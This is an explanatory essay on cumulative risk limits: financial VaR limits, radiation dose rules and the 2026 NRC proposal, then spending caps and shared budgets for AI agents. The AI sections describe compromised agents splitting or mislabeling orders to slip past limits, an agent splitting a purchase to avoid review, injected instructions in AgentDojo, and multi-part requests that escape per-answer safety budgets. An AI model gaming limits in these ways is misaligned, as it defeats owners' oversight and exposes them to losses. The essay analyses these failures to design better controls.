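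Basak and Shapiro suggest limiting the expected loss instead, with each shortfall weighted by the price of protection against it. The last row of the table caps this amount at $10. The plan with the VaR limit would exceed the cap, at 0.15 × 75 = $11.25, so the investor has to buy more protection against a crash.

Domenico Cuoco, Hua He and Sergei Isaenko reach a different conclusion in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* (2008). In their model, the firm keeps recalculating VaR over a short period ahead, using current information. They find that a trader with a VaR limit always takes less risk than one without, and extreme losses become less likely.

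The models differ mainly in when the firm applies the limit. Basak and Shapiro's investor has to meet it only once, using the probabilities as of the first day. In the example, suppose the market has fallen by midyear and a good year is no longer possible. The chance of a crash is now 4/24, or about 17%, so a firm that reapplied the 5% limit would reject the portfolio. Planning methods for expected limits can also either set a limit once or reapply it at every step.

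Reapplying the limit in this example leaves only one portfolio that passes both tests, $100 in cash, which earns nothing. Cuoco and colleagues' limit allows more risk because it measures losses from the portfolio's current value, not from a fixed target. But after a loss, the limit is measured from the new, lower value, so a trader can keep losing money. A firm that wants to limit total losses therefore still needs a stop-loss limit.

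Cuoco and colleagues also assume that prices move without sudden jumps. Over a short period, VaR then depends only on the size and mix of the positions, so a VaR limit works as a limit on exposure. They show that any ES limit has an equivalent VaR limit in this setting, so switching to ES would gain nothing.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) add jumps to a model of an investor with a VaR limit. They find that the investor moves towards insuring the portfolio, which makes the problem Basak and Shapiro identified less severe.

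The models also give different results for the market as a whole. Basak and Shapiro calculate that investors with VaR limits make share prices more volatile in falling markets. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg extend their work in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* and find that such investors tend to reduce volatility, but that in some cases extreme losses become more likely.

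Cuoco and colleagues' timing is closer to practice, since banks normally recalculate VaR every day. But daily recalculation doesn't help with a loss that is too rare to affect one-day VaR. Suppose a trader sells insurance against a crash that has a 0.5% chance of happening each day. The position's one-day 99% VaR is zero every morning, however large the payout would be. Over 250 independent trading days, the chance of having to pay at least once is about 71%.

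## Radiation dose limits

An employer adds up the radiation dose a worker has received during the year, and each new job has to fit within what is left of the limit. The trader in the last example, by contrast, starts every morning with a VaR of zero, however many risky days came before.

Radiation dose measures the energy that radiation deposits in the body, weighted for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches. The unit is the millisievert (mSv), and most people receive about 2 or 3 mSv a year from natural sources.

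### Why small doses count

Regulators add doses together because they assume that the chance of a fatal cancer rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level at the bottom. This assumption is the linear no-threshold model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, uses a coefficient of 5 in 100,000 per mSv in a rule it proposed in July 2026. For doses *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>*n*</sub>, in mSv, that gives

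$$\text{added risk} = 0.00005 \times (d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n)$$

A total dose of 50 mSv raises a lifetime risk of about 20% by 0.25 percentage points, whether the dose comes from one job or fifty. The running total is therefore the right thing to track, as it is with money.

Some radiation injuries, such as skin burns, happen only above a threshold dose, so a limit set below the threshold prevents them entirely. US law has separate limits of this kind for the skin and the eyes. If the linear model is right, cancer has no such threshold, and a limit can only cap the added risk.

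The main objection is that nobody has observed the straight line at low doses. Researchers extrapolate it from people who received much higher doses, especially atomic bomb survivors. If 100,000 people each receive 10 mSv, the model predicts 50 cancer deaths on top of the about 20,000 that would happen anyway. Chance alone makes the 20,000 vary by about 126 (one standard deviation), so a study of these people couldn't detect the extra 50. Cells also repair damaged DNA, so the true risk at low doses may be smaller than the line implies, or zero.

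In 2007 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, kept the linear no-threshold model and described the support for it from studies of exposed people as "considerable, although not decisive". In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rejected three petitions to abandon the model, which had argued that low doses may be good for people. The 2026 proposal is more critical of the model but still finds no alternative ready for use in regulation. It also cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that a threshold for cancer, if there is one, is no higher than 10 mSv.

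### From five years to 24 minutes

The ICRP recommends that a worker receive at most 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, and never more than 50 mSv in a single year. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards use the same figures. A job with dose *a* then has to pass two running-total checks:

$$D_{\text{1 year}} + a \le 50, \qquad D_{\text{5 years}} + a \le 100$$

A worker who received 85 mSv over the previous four years can receive only 15 mSv this year, even though the annual limit alone would allow 50.

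US law has only the annual check. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Occupational Dose Limits* (1991) allows 50 mSv every year, so a US worker could legally receive 250 mSv in five years. The NRC considered and rejected the ICRP's five-year average when it wrote the rule. The rule requires employers to deduct from a worker's annual limit any dose received in other jobs that year. Otherwise, a contractor who moved from plant to plant could legally receive 50 mSv at each one.

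Some sites set a lower administrative limit to keep a margin. Suppose a plant sets this limit at 20 mSv a year and a worker has received 12 mSv so far. Before a valve repair, the radiation protection staff measure the dose rate near the valve and estimate how long the work will take. They then write a work permit that lists the protective equipment, the dose the worker may receive on the job and the alarm settings for the worker's dosimeter. Here the job allowance is 0.5 mSv, well within the remaining 8 mSv.

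On the first visit the worker receives 0.3 mSv, which leaves 0.2 mSv. If the dose rate at the valve is 0.5 mSv an hour, the stay time is

$$\frac{0.2\ \text{mSv}}{0.5\ \text{mSv/h}} = 0.4\ \text{h} = 24\ \text{minutes}$$

The worker also receives a dose while walking out. If the walk takes two minutes at the same dose rate, the worker has to stop work after 22 minutes. The same correction applies to the car that needs enough fuel to get from the village to the filling station.

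The stay time also depends on the survey being right. If the dose rate has risen to 1.5 mSv an hour since the survey, a worker who stays the full 24 minutes receives 0.6 mSv, three times the remaining allowance. An electronic dosimeter guards against this by measuring the dose as it builds up. An alarm set at 0.16 mSv would normally sound after about 19 minutes, leaving nearly five minutes to get out. At the higher rate it would sound after 6.4 minutes and leave only 1.6 minutes, which is too short for a two-minute walk. A second alarm on the dose rate, set at 1 mSv an hour for example, would sound as soon as the worker arrived.

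The alarms are reliable only if the dosimeter readings are accurate, and the readings were far too low for workers at Fukushima who had covered their dosimeters with lead.

### Doses that a dosimeter can't see

A worker can also breathe in radioactive dust, which goes on irradiating the body for years. The rules count the whole dose over the next 50 years in the year the worker inhales the dust, even though most of the harm comes later.

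To make this workable, the US rules convert the annual limit into concentrations in air. For most purposes, a worker who breathes air at the listed concentration for 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, receives the full 50 mSv. An hour at that concentration therefore costs 0.025 mSv. If *D* is the external dose in mSv and *h* the number of such hours, the combined check is

$$\frac{D}{50} + \frac{h}{2000} \le 1$$

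A worker with 30 mSv of external dose and 600 hours has used 0.6 + 0.3, or 90% of the year's budget.

Where information is missing, the rules tend to overestimate the dose. If the employer knows which radioactive substances are in the air but not how much of each, it has to use the strictest concentration limit among them. But for certain materials that leave the lungs slowly, an employer may delay recording the dose for up to seven months while it takes more measurements. During that time, the worker's recorded total can be too low unless the employer includes an estimate.

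When a worker declares a pregnancy, the dose to the fetus is limited to 5 mSv for the whole pregnancy, and the employer must try to avoid large departures above an even monthly rate. If the fetus has already received 4.5 mSv or more by then, the employer may allow another 0.5 mSv. The total dose can therefore end slightly above 5 mSv with the employer still in compliance.

### As low as reasonably achievable

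Suppose the valve job takes 20 minutes. It fits within the allowance, so it passes the check, and the limit gives nobody a reason to reduce the dose further. A lead blanket that halved the dose rate would cut the dose by 0.08 mSv. In the linear model, that cut would reduce the worker's risk by as much as it would for someone right at the limit.

For this reason, the limit comes with a second rule, which is to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). In *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, Pappas (2026) describes it as a duty to keep reducing doses even when they are below the maximum.

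The safety of radiation work depends heavily on the second rule. The NRC meant its 1991 limit of 50 mSv a year to make radiation work about as safe as work in other industries. Under the linear model, however, a year at the full limit eventually kills about one worker in 400, while logging, one of the most dangerous jobs in the United States, kills roughly one in 1,000 a year. The NRC's comparison therefore holds only if most workers stay far below the limit. According to the NRC, workers rarely reach even a small fraction of it, largely because of employers' ALARA programs.

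Applying "reasonably" requires a way to compare dose with cost. The NRC values each mSv of dose avoided per person at $520 in 2014 dollars, or roughly $10 million per death avoided. This puts a price on harm, like the λ used earlier for expected totals, but a job that exceeds the dose limit still fails, whatever it is worth.

The result still depends on what counts as one decision. Saving 0.08 mSv is worth about $43, so a $2,000 shield fails the cost test for a single valve job. But if workers do the same job 200 times a year, a permanent shield saves nearly 17 mSv a year, worth about $8,700. A plant that applied the test to each job separately would still reject the shield.

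### Several sources, many workers

The US public limit is 1 mSv a year, but someone may live near more than one source of radiation, and the operator of one source can't see what the others release. Regulators therefore set dose constraints, which cap the dose from a single source at a fraction of the limit. For many US sites, the constraint on releases to the air is 0.1 mSv a year for the most exposed person, so ten such sources near one house would add up to no more than 1 mSv if each stayed within its constraint. This is the same approach as giving each failure condition in an aircraft a fixed share. A site that exceeds its constraint must report and correct the excess, but it hasn't necessarily broken the public limit. Studies of 412 facilities for the US Environmental Protection Agency found that most caused doses of no more than 0.01 mSv a year, and none exceeded 0.1 mSv.

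Limits per person have a different gap, because they don't bound the collective dose, which is the sum of everyone's doses. Suppose a repair takes four hours of work at 10 mSv an hour, and each worker also receives 0.5 mSv on the way in and out:

| Workers | Dose to each | Collective dose | Expected cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.5 mSv | 41 mSv | 0.0021 |
| 4 | 10.5 mSv | 42 mSv | 0.0021 |
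| 10 | 4.5 mSv | 45 mSv | 0.0023 |
| 40 | 1.5 mSv | 60 mSv | 0.0030 |

Under a site limit of 20 mSv, the job fails the check with a crew of two and passes with a crew of four. A larger crew lowers each worker's recorded dose but increases the total harm predicted by the linear model. The NRC says plants sometimes bring in extra workers to keep each person's dose below the limit.

Sharing a dose among more workers can be justified, since it is arguably unfair for two people to bear all of a risk that ten could share. The individual limit can't account for the extra harm from sharing, but ALARA can, because its international definition covers the number of people exposed as well as the size of each dose. At $520 per mSv, using ten workers instead of four adds about $1,560 of harm, which the plant can compare with the benefit of lower individual doses.

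### Planned special exposures and emergencies

US law lets an employer deliberately exceed the annual limit through a planned special exposure, but only in an exceptional situation with no practical alternative. The employer must authorize the dose in writing beforehand, explain the risks to the worker and find out the worker's lifetime dose.

Planned special exposures have separate limits of 50 mSv in any year and 250 mSv over a lifetime, so a worker could receive 100 mSv in one year under the ordinary and special limits together. Any dose above the ordinary limit, including from an accident, also counts toward the special limits. If an accident gives someone 80 mSv, the 30 mSv excess leaves at most 20 mSv for planned special exposures that year and 220 mSv for the rest of the worker's life. The NRC has received no report of a planned special exposure since the rule began in 1991, and suspects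 that the paperwork deters employers.

Emergencies need a different exception. A worker whose job fails the check can normally leave, but in an emergency, leaving could endanger anyone trapped inside. The US Environmental Protection Agency's emergency guidance therefore allows doses of up to 250 mSv to save lives, and more for volunteers who understand the risk.

### The changes proposed in the United States

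In May 2025, President Trump directed the NRC in Executive Order 14300 to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and ALARA. The NRC (2026) announced its proposal on July 1, 2026, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls it potentially the most significant revision of the NRC's radiation protection standards since 1991. The comment period closed on August 31, but the rule is not yet final. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists February 17, 2027 as the expected date.

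The order also asked the NRC to consider replacing the current approach with fixed limits. The purest version would be a "go/no-go" system, in which any dose under the limit is acceptable. The NRC rejected this because there is no scientific consensus on a dose below which radiation can't cause cancer. It would keep the linear model as a basis for its rules and keep the general limits of 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public.

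ALARA would go. The NRC argues that people have stopped paying attention to the word "reasonably", and that some plants spend far more than $520 to avoid each mSv. In its place would come a "graded approach", in which set doses trigger set actions. The NRC's examples for workers are already in its rules:

| Expected dose in a year | What the employer has to do |
|---|---|
| Above 1 mSv | Train the worker in radiation safety |
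| Above 5 mSv | Monitor the worker's individual dose |
| Above 50 mSv | Use a formal exception |

These examples leave a wide gap between 5 and 50 mSv. The NRC plans to fill it with guidance under which an employer could justify skipping a protective measure that costs more than $520 per mSv saved. If employers applied that test to every job, much of ALARA would survive, with a fixed price per mSv. But the proposal defines the graded approach's purpose as ensuring that nobody exceeds the limit, whereas ALARA also aims to reduce risk below it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the NRC is dropping ALARA while confirming the science behind it. The logic of that objection seems right, since under the linear model saving 1 mSv reduces risk as much at 10 mSv as at 49. The NRC's better argument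 is that money spent on avoiding tiny doses can do more good elsewhere.

The proposal would also let workers use allowance left over from earlier years. An employer could authorize a total of up to 100 mSv in one year, as long as the dose over that year and the previous four stayed within 250 mSv. For a worker who received 20 mSv in each of the last four years, the ICRP's limits would allow 20 mSv this year, the current US limit 50, and the new process 100. The NRC reasons that an annual limit is just part of a lifetime limit, which fits the linear model. However, the unused allowance exists mostly because employers kept doses low, and using it later would cancel some of that benefit.

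For the public, the constraint on releases to the air would rise from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year, so four sources at the constraint could together give a person 1 mSv, which now takes ten. A site could propose a higher constraint, below 1 mSv, if reducing its releases would cost too much. Two neighboring sites could then each give the same person 0.6 mSv, for a total of 1.2 mSv. The NRC could also approve public limits above 1 mSv case by case.

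Another change would remove the limit of 0.02 mSv in any one hour for areas open to the public. The NRC points out that receiving the full annual limit of 1 mSv at once would have little effect on health. But under the hourly limit, it takes at least 50 hours to reach 1 mSv, which gives an operator time to notice a problem.

The Department of Energy, which regulates its own sites, has acted separately, and its position is less clear. Camacho (2026), in *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects*, reported that on January 9 the energy secretary initialed a memo about ending ALARA. A week later, a spokesperson quoted in Exchange Monitor's *DOE denies ditching ALARA; review sought in 2025 executive order* said that the department had not removed or changed its ALARA standards. By July, McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate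 a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reported that the department had stopped using ALARA. The spokesperson's statement and the July report could both have been true when they were made. According to the memo text in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Department of Energy Seeks to Eliminate Radiation Protections*, the department would remove ALARA from its rule for workers only after a formal rulemaking.

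It is hard to predict whether doses will creep up towards the limits. McDermott reports that the NRC says the limits are well below levels associated with health effects, and that other standards and industry practices will remain. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the proposal itself, which cites evidence that any cancer threshold is at most 10 mSv, a fifth of the annual limit for workers. The second is more convincing for existing plants, which could keep their current programs. The NRC expects the changes to save the industry only about $9.5 million a year, and its chairman thinks they will mainly benefit companies designing new, smaller reactors.

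## Spending caps and rate limits for AI agents

Cloud billing data can lag an AI agent's spending by about a day. Providers can count calls and tokens much sooner, so many of their controls limit those instead and affect the bill only indirectly.

### What each control bounds

| Control | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Calls or tokens per minute | The total over a month |
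| Output cap on each call | The length of one answer | The number of calls and the length of their inputs |
| Step limit | The number of calls in one run | The cost of each call and the number of runs |
| Spending limit on an account or project | The combined bill of every agent using it | Each agent's share, and spending with other providers |
| Spending alert | Nothing | Everything |

A rate limit and a cap on the cost of each call together bound total spending, but very loosely. Suppose an agent may make 60 calls a minute and no call can cost more than 10 cents. It can then spend $6 a minute, or $8,640 a day and about $260,000 a month. To hold it to $1,000 a month through the rate limit alone, the owner would have to allow only about one call every four minutes.

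An output cap doesn't limit the cost of input. Many agents send their whole history to the model with every call, so each call costs more than the one before. Khan cites a tool that used up to 2 million tokens in a single call. Step limits don't reliably control cost either. When Khan ran a retry loop with a budget of about half a cent, tools that only limited steps spent up to 14 times the budget.

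Spending limits come closest to what most owners want. According to Khan, OpenAI lets customers limit spending for a whole organization, Anthropic lets them limit it for a workspace (one part of an account), and AWS can cut off a service automatically once spending passes a threshold. A faulty agent can't bypass these limits, so Khan considers them stronger than any check inside the agent's own program. But they can't limit what one agent spends in a session, or total spending across several providers. If ten agents share a $1,000 limit, one agent stuck in a loop can use it all and stop the other nine.

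A limit that nobody can bypass may still act too late. InfoQ (2026) discusses a $14,000 bill run up with a stolen key. AWS's automatic cutoff depends on budget data that AWS refreshes only periodically, and one practitioner estimated that the whole $14,000 could be spent before the cutoff took effect. AWS's activity log shows a call within minutes, so a monitor that multiplies logged calls by their prices can react hours before one that relies on billing data, though still only after the calls have happened.

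### The accounting agent

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultants. A financial-services company had an agent that looked for errors in its accounts and could read and change its billing databases. The failure began without any attack, when the agent came across a corrupted empty value and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to fix the record, and in less than an hour it made more than 15,000 paid API calls, ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

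The calls cost about $3.30 each, and the agent made more than 250 a minute. A limit of 60 calls a minute would have reduced that hour's cost to about $12,000. A check that reserved each call's cost in advance against a $500 budget would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, or roughly 36 seconds. An alert based on billing data might not have arrived until the next day.

Churchill concludes that the company needed a spending cap that halts the agent, not a dashboard that reports the cost afterwards. Such a cap would have saved nearly all the money. But it limits only the price of the calls, and this agent could also change financial records. Even 150 attempts could do a lot of damage to those records, so the company also needed a much lower limit on failed attempts, perhaps three per record.

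### Khan's catalog of overruns

To find out what goes wrong in practice, Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 software projects for building agents. Each project had at least 1,000 stars on GitHub and either offered a budget setting or already had an issue about overspending. Khan searched for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", kept 110 reports from 2023 to April 2026, and classified 63 of them as confirmed overruns. In most of the other 47, a developer acknowledged that a control was missing or a user asked for one.

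Most of the losses were modest. The largest confirmed loss was about $2,150, and one user of Anthropic's coding agent spent $235 in four days because of a loop. Retry loops were the most common cause, accounting for 27 of the 110 reports. Another 22 involved costs that the software failed to show correctly. These categories are approximate, because a second rater often assigned reports to different ones.

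As Khan points out, the catalog can't show how common overruns are. Khan chose the projects partly because they had budget problems, then searched them for more. Nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble in the same period, and the catalog leaves out closed products and incidents that companies kept private. Khan also observes that no overrun in the catalog was stopped before a user had paid for it, but a catalog of overruns would be very unlikely to include one stopped that early.

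As a partial check, Khan looked at 20 popular projects chosen without using the budget keywords and found relevant reports in 12. This makes it less likely that the problem is peculiar to the original 21 projects. However, only one person classified these reports, often from a title and first comment. The result is also the share of projects with at least one report, so it doesn't measure the share of agents that overspend.

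Even the count of 63 confirmed overruns is less certain than it looks, because it comes from a grouping that readers can't reconstruct from the published labels. The second rater agreed closely with Khan on a separate classification, which sorted the reports into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, developers' statements and feature requests.

### Three agents and one budget

Eleven of the 110 reports involve an agent that hands work to several others at once. Khan reproduced the problem with three agents that shared a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each agent checked the budget, made a call that cost 23 units, and then recorded the cost. All three checked the budget before any had recorded a cost, so all three made their calls and spent a total of 69 units.

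| Design | Budget | Calls made | Units spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check first, record afterwards | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared budget with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Three equal budgets | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Three equal budgets | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

A lock lets only one agent at a time check the budget and reserve part of it. With a budget of 60 units and a reservation of 31 units per call, only one call fit, although two calls would have used 46 units. When Khan divided the 60 units equally among the three agents, each got 20, which was too little to reserve a single call, so none ran. With 100 units, each agent got about 33 and all three calls ran.

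The 30 runs of each design were nearly identical because Khan set the model to vary its answers as little as possible. The experiment therefore shows how the fault happens, but not how often in practice. With a slightly larger budget of 69 units, even the faulty design would have stayed within the limit, so a programmer could test it and find nothing wrong.

### What high reservations cost

Khan's default estimate reserves four to six times the actual cost of a call. How much work this blocks depends on the size of the budget. In one test, an agent with 40 tasks and a five-cent budget completed 22 tasks and spent $0.0404 before the library blocked the other 18. The remaining $0.0096 would have covered about five more tasks at the average cost, but the library reserved about 5.6 times the actual cost, or roughly one cent per task, so no further task fit within the budget.

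An agent that makes one call at a time leaves at most about one reservation unspent. A one-cent reservation is a fifth of a five-cent budget but a negligible part of a $1,000 one. When many calls run at once, their reservations add up and can leave a substantial part of even a large budget unspent.

Models that reason at length before answering are harder to budget for. Khan reports that their hidden reasoning can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and that reservations for such calls came to 12 to 40 times the actual cost. Some providers let the customer cap the number of reasoning tokens. At $15 per million tokens, a cap of 1,024 limits the cost of reasoning to about 1.5 cents a call, which the library can add to its reservation.

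The cap can fail if the provider reports too little usage. Khan simulated this with 1,000 sessions at each level of underreporting. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 sessions went over budget. When it reported a fifth, all 1,000 did, by an average of 138%. In a similar simulation, comparing the records with the true bill after every three calls cut the average excess to 23%. Comparisons this frequent may not be possible with real billing data that arrives a day late.

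### Fifty purchasing agents

The orders an agent places can cost far more than its model calls. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates a fleet of 50 purchasing agents at one company. The agents are simple random processes that propose orders, not language models.

Each agent buys for one product line, may place orders of up to $50,000, and has its own rate limit. The company can tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a trading day, where exposure means the money it would lose after recovering what it can, such as by cancelling or reselling orders. A typical order is worth about $15,000. On average the company can recover 75% of an order's value, so a typical order adds about $3,750 of exposure.

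The agents rarely order anything for most of the day. Then an alert about rising supplier prices makes each agent 100 times as likely to order for a short period. Based on the simulation's settings, the agents propose about 125 orders during this period and about 24 during the rest of the day.

Every order passed its own agent's checks, yet the fleet exceeded the $250,000 tolerance in all 300 runs. Average exposure was 2.4 times the tolerance, or about $600,000. It rose to 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times, or about $12 million, with 1,000. A fleet of ten stayed within the tolerance.

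The figure of 48 is high mostly because the fleet grew to 20 times its size while the company's tolerance stayed at $250,000 (20 × 2.4 = 48). A company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably tolerate more exposure than one with 50. Even so, limits on each agent can't replace a limit on the fleet, because someone would have to tighten every agent's limit each time the company added an agent.

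### A shared budget for the fleet

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a budget that the whole fleet shares. Before an order goes out, a program that the agents can't alter reserves 52% of the order's value from it. Only 5% of orders lose more than that. For a $15,000 order, the program reserves $7,800, so the $250,000 budget covers about 32 such orders.

With this budget, none of the 300 runs exceeded the tolerance. Actual exposure averaged 48% of the tolerance because the charge is about twice the average loss. Dividing the budget equally among the agents would give each one $5,000, which isn't enough for one typical order.

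The shared budget also works when agents split up their orders. In one test, compromised agents tried to move $1.5 million by breaking it into orders small enough to pass each agent's own limit. The separate limits let through the full amount, while the shared budget let through $459,000. Dividing the money more finely made no difference because the charge to the budget depends on the value of the orders, not their number. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced the total to $200,000.

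Charges can also reflect how reversible an action is. A draft order that the company can cancel should carry a smaller charge than a signed long-term contract. In a test with a mix of refundable and final orders, charging by type let the fleet complete 1.8 times as much business, by value, as a cap on the face value of all orders. This ratio fell to 1.2 as the types became more alike.

### Blocked orders

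The shared budget let through all the routine orders before the burst but only 14% of those during it. Some of the blocked orders may have been good ones, since buying before a price rise can save money. The study counts them but doesn't estimate what the company loses by missing them.

Once the burst has used up the budget, the check also blocks nearly every other order until the budget renews, including routine purchases unrelated to the price alert. Doubling the budget leaves more room for these orders, but a third of the runs with the doubled budget exceeded the company's tolerance.

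Two changes worked better. One let an approver authorize up to 50 extra orders in each window. This allowed 93% of the orders after the burst and added $75,000 of exposure. The study doesn't count approved exposure as a breach, but even if it did, the average total would be about $195,000, which is below the tolerance. The other limited any one group of agents to 60% of the budget. When one group went out of control, this raised the share of orders that another group could complete from 48% to 89%.

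The company could instead let every order through and halt the fleet once losses reached $250,000. This circuit breaker does no harm on quiet days. Exposure ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when loss data reached the breaker instantly, but at 2.2 times when the data arrived 50 time steps late, barely better than the 2.4 times without any fleet-wide control. The burst itself lasts 50 steps, so the agents have already placed the orders by the time the delayed breaker reacts.

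### When the charges are wrong

Charges that are too low are harder to detect than charges that are too high. With charges at half their correct size, the fleet exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs while the records looked normal. With charges at four times their correct size, the fleet could complete only 5% of the business it proposed, a loss that somebody will notice and correct.

A charge that is adequate under ordinary conditions can also be too low when many agents buy the same goods at once. The 52% charge assumes that the company can recover about 75% of an order's value on average. But if a common event triggers the same purchase by every agent, the company may have to resell all the goods at once after prices have fallen. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler model this by lowering average recovery to 25% during the burst of purchases. A $15,000 order then loses $11,250 on average, while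 its charge is still $7,800. The fleet exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs, although its recorded charges never exceeded the budget.

Wang's theorem on risk charges, described earlier, requires each charge to be valid given whatever led the agent to choose the action. An order placed because of a price alert is riskier than an average order, so a charge based on all orders understates its risk.

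Raising the charges as soon as the burst begins would fix the problem, but there is very little time to do it. With a delay of five time steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and with a delay of ten, the higher charges made no difference. The fleet proposes about 2.5 orders per step during the burst, or 25 in ten steps, and the budget covers only about 32 typical orders. After ten steps, most or all of the budget has been used at the old rate.

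A company that can't detect a burst this quickly could charge every order as if a burst were under way. It would stay within its tolerance but block many more orders on ordinary days. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler consider the main unsolved problem to be how to set charges that account for such common causes. Incorrect labels cause similar trouble. When compromised agents falsely labeled final transfers as refundable, they moved $1 million and the fleet exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs.

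### Do real agents act together?

The simulation assumes that one event can push many agents into the same action. To test this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analyzed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In τ-bench, agents handle customer-service requests. AgentDojo tests whether agents follow malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. About 22% of the agents' tool calls affected the outside world, such as by paying, deleting or sending something.

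In τ-bench, the task largely determined which of these actions an agent took, and separate runs of the same task matched far more often than expected by chance. In AgentDojo, runs with the same hidden instruction had the same kind of external action in 84% of cases on average, even though the users' tasks differed.

This supports the assumption that agents in the same situation act alike, but it isn't surprising. If a customer is entitled to a refund, every competent agent should issue one. The categories are also broad, so some of the 84% may reflect messages or payments that users had asked for.

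More importantly, the recordings contain no information about losses. A shared budget handles simultaneous orders well as long as each charge is correct. It failed in the simulation because recovery fell for every order at once, and no benchmark run shows how often that happens or how far recovery falls. The 59% figure therefore depends on an assumption that the benchmark doesn't test.

### A safety budget within a single answer

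A language model also makes a series of small decisions when it writes, one for each token. In *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give each answer a budget for harmful content and track how much of it remains as the text grows.

A separate model assigns a charge *c* to each new piece of text, based on how harmful it seems. If *z* is the remaining budget, then

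$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. When γ is 1, this is ordinary subtraction, so a charge of 4 reduces a budget of 10 to 6. When γ is smaller, later harm counts for less, and dividing by γ converts the remaining budget into units of later harm.

At each stage, the language model drafts several possible continuations, and the program keeps the most promising ones, without retraining the model. A small additional network uses the model's internal state and the remaining budget to predict how helpful the finished answer will be and whether it will stay within the budget. Drafts that seem likely to exceed the budget get a large penalty. If every draft fails, the program changes the word probabilities so that the model generates different words.

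Ji and colleagues prove that an ideal version, in which exceeding the budget has an infinite penalty, stays within the budget with probability one. Any policy with even a small chance of exceeding the budget would have an infinite expected cost, so if the best policy's expected cost is finite, it must have zero chance of going over. This assumes that at least one policy always stays within the budget, such as refusing to answer when refusals count little enough against the budget.

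The tested program falls short of this ideal because its penalty is large but finite, it considers only a limited number of drafts, and its predictions can be wrong. The share of answers that stayed within the budget was 91.04% with Alpaca-7B, a small model without safety training, and 100% with Beaver-7B, which has safety training. Both results were better than those of the other methods compared.

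Methods that put a fixed penalty on harm could keep average harm reasonable, but they all let some answers go over the budget and were too cautious with answers that were already safe. Methods that choose one token at a time gained nothing from tracking the budget, because the remaining budget didn't affect their choices until it ran out, when it was too late to recover. This is the dead-end problem from hard spending limits. Ji and colleagues' program avoids some of these dead ends by looking ahead. One of the token-by-token methods kept its answers safe mainly by making them very short, which also made them unhelpful.

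The percentages show how often recorded harm scores stayed within the budget, not how often answers were harmless. Ji and colleagues used the same kind of harm score to track the budget and to measure success, so harmful text with a low score would count as safe. They also leave jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get around a model's safety training, to future work.

The budget also resets with each answer. A user who asks for dangerous instructions in ten parts gets ten budgets, and no check adds up the parts. Extending the budget to a whole conversation would be harder, because the program can discard a bad draft before anyone sees it but can't take back an earlier answer.

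### Budgets stated in the instructions

The simplest way to give an agent a budget is to state it in the instructions and rely on the model to keep to it. Recent models can do this well in some settings. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 of Chen and colleagues' budget tasks. But a model that fails 10% of the time would pass 27 tasks in a row about 6% of the time, so this result can't show that failures are rare enough to rely on instructions alone for a hard limit.

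To keep to a stated budget, an agent also has to know what it is being charged. A seller lists the price of an order, but an agent may not be able to see what its own calls cost. To obey a $500 limit, the accounting agent would have had to know that each attempt cost about $3.30 and keep count through 150 failures.

Ji and colleagues argue that instructions alone can't guarantee consistently safe answers. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler go further by not letting the model set its own charges, since an attacker who controls the model could give every action a low charge.

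Telling an agent its budget is still useful when an outside check enforces the limit, because the agent can then save money for later purchases. If it miscounts, the check will block any order that would exceed the limit.

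## Gaming near the limit

Gaming a limit means passing its check while defeating its purpose. A purchasing agent that spends $998 of its $1,000 budget on things the office needs isn't gaming the budget, because it is doing what the owner intended. But if the owner also reviews every order above $500, an agent that buys a $900 desk in two orders of $450 is gaming that limit, because the office gets the same desk for the same money without the owner's review.

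Limits are supposed to change behavior, so a change in behavior near the limit isn't enough to show gaming. You can't tell from the running total whether the agent has reduced the actual harm or only the recorded harm.

### Incentives at a sharp limit

Let *V*(*H*) be what an agent gains from activity that causes harm *H*, let *Ĥ* be the recorded harm, and let *P* be the penalty for going over the budget *B*. The agent's payoff is

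$$V(H) - P\cdot \mathbf{1}[\hat H > B]$$

where the last term is *P* if the record is over budget and zero otherwise. Extra harm costs the agent nothing until the record reaches *B*, and then a tiny amount more costs *P*. If a worker's recorded dose is 30 mSv, one more mSv costs the employer nothing. If it is 50 mSv, one more costs the employer a trained worker for the rest of the year. Shaving a little off the reading is worth nothing in the first case and a lot in the second.

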